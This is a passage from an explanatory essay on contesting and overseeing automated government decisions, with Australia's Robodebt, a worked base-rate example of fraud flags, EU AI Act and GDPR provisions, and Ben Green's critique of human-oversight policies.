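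The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under the rule, a court would look into a claim that a recording was fake only if there was some evidence of fabrication. The party relying on the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. The evidence requirement should discourage lawyers from casting doubt on every recording, which might otherwise lead jurors to distrust genuine ones. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had dealt with a deepfake issue.

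### How contesting differs from supervising

A juror has no stake in the result and hears both sides, whereas someone contesting an automated decision about themselves wants a particular outcome and sees only one case. They also know things about their own life that the system may have wrong.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme of the late 2010s, for example, the government took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If the average was higher than the income people had reported while on benefits, it demanded money back. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight, so they seemed to owe money even if they had honestly reported no income while unemployed.

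People in this position didn't need training to know that the figure was wrong. Proving it was harder because they had to find old payslips. It helped to know that averaging had produced the figure. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt.

Other errors don't show up in a single case. Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones, and 1 claim in 200 is fraudulent. Of 10,000 claims, 50 are fraudulent, and the software flags 40 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 honest claims, so only 40 of the roughly 140 flagged claims, or 29%, are fraudulent.

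An official who tells a claimant that the software flags just 1% of honest people invites the prosecutor's fallacy, which here is the mistake of concluding that a flagged person has only a 1% chance of being honest. Even claimants who know they are honest need to know how common fraud is, or how many earlier flags were wrong, to show how weak the flag is as evidence. People who contest decisions seldom see these figures or comparable cases, but the agency can collect both.

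Even if everyone who appealed had a good case, appeals would leave many errors in place. People have little reason to contest a mistake in their favour, and some of those harmed are too ill, busy or confused to appeal. An agency therefore can't treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its system is accurate.

### Can instruction help people contest a decision?

Experiments on appeals have mostly measured whether people found the process fair. Their answers don't show whether people can find an error in a decision and persuade a reviewer to correct it, or whether instruction makes them better at it.

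To test this, an experimenter could give people the records of a fictional claimant and a set of decisions about that person, some right and some wrong. A random half would get instructions, for example to ask which data the system used, compare each figure with the records and correct any errors. Reviewers who didn't know which people had been instructed would then decide their appeals.

The experimenter would need to count successful appeals against right decisions as well as wrong ones, because instructions on how to argue might help people with bad cases as much as those with good ones. A more persuasive consultant has this effect in the debate experiments. Instructions on checking the data should mainly help people with good cases.

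People contesting an automated decision have an advantage over most overseers when the error is about their own circumstances. Someone who knows their true income can supply the right figure, whereas pupils who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT usually replaced it with another wrong answer. It is much harder for people contesting a decision to find an error in how the software weighs correct data.

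### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover both overseers and people affected by decisions.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that supply or use AI | Measures to give staff sufficient AI literacy (2024 text) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system and override its output |
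| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using most of the high-risk systems the Act lists | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that let a machine alone make significant decisions | In certain cases, a right to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision |

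Article 4 has applied since February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act doesn't set a minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate for overseers, or require employers to test whether training improved anyone's judgment. An employer's staff could all have certificates from a course like the half-day face-matching class, even though the course taught them nothing useful.

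Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. Two separate checks can catch more false matches than one, particularly if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

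The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the position of people who contest automated decisions. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. An organisation might, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result. Robodebt claimants could have used such an explanation to find the averaging error.

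However, Article 22 applies only when a machine alone makes the decision. If an organisation gives a human overseer a genuine part in it, the person affected can't use Article 22 to contest the decision, even if the overseer catches few of the machine's errors.

### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they require overseers to do things that the available evidence suggests people cannot do. Green also argues that these policies can make matters worse by legitimizing faulty systems. An agency can point to its overseer as a safeguard, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

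Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the system went into use.

One reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. A named official, unlike a program, can give reasons, answer questions and face consequences. People may reasonably want someone to answer for a decision that affects them, even if the decision is right. An overseer can also shut down a system that has plainly failed, which takes much less skill than finding one wrong answer among twenty.

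These are good reasons to make somebody responsible for a system, but they don't require a person to approve every output. A senior official could answer for the system as a whole, publish its error rates and have the power to suspend it. That would be fairer than blaming a caseworker who had fifteen seconds to check each decision and no way to see the evidence behind it.
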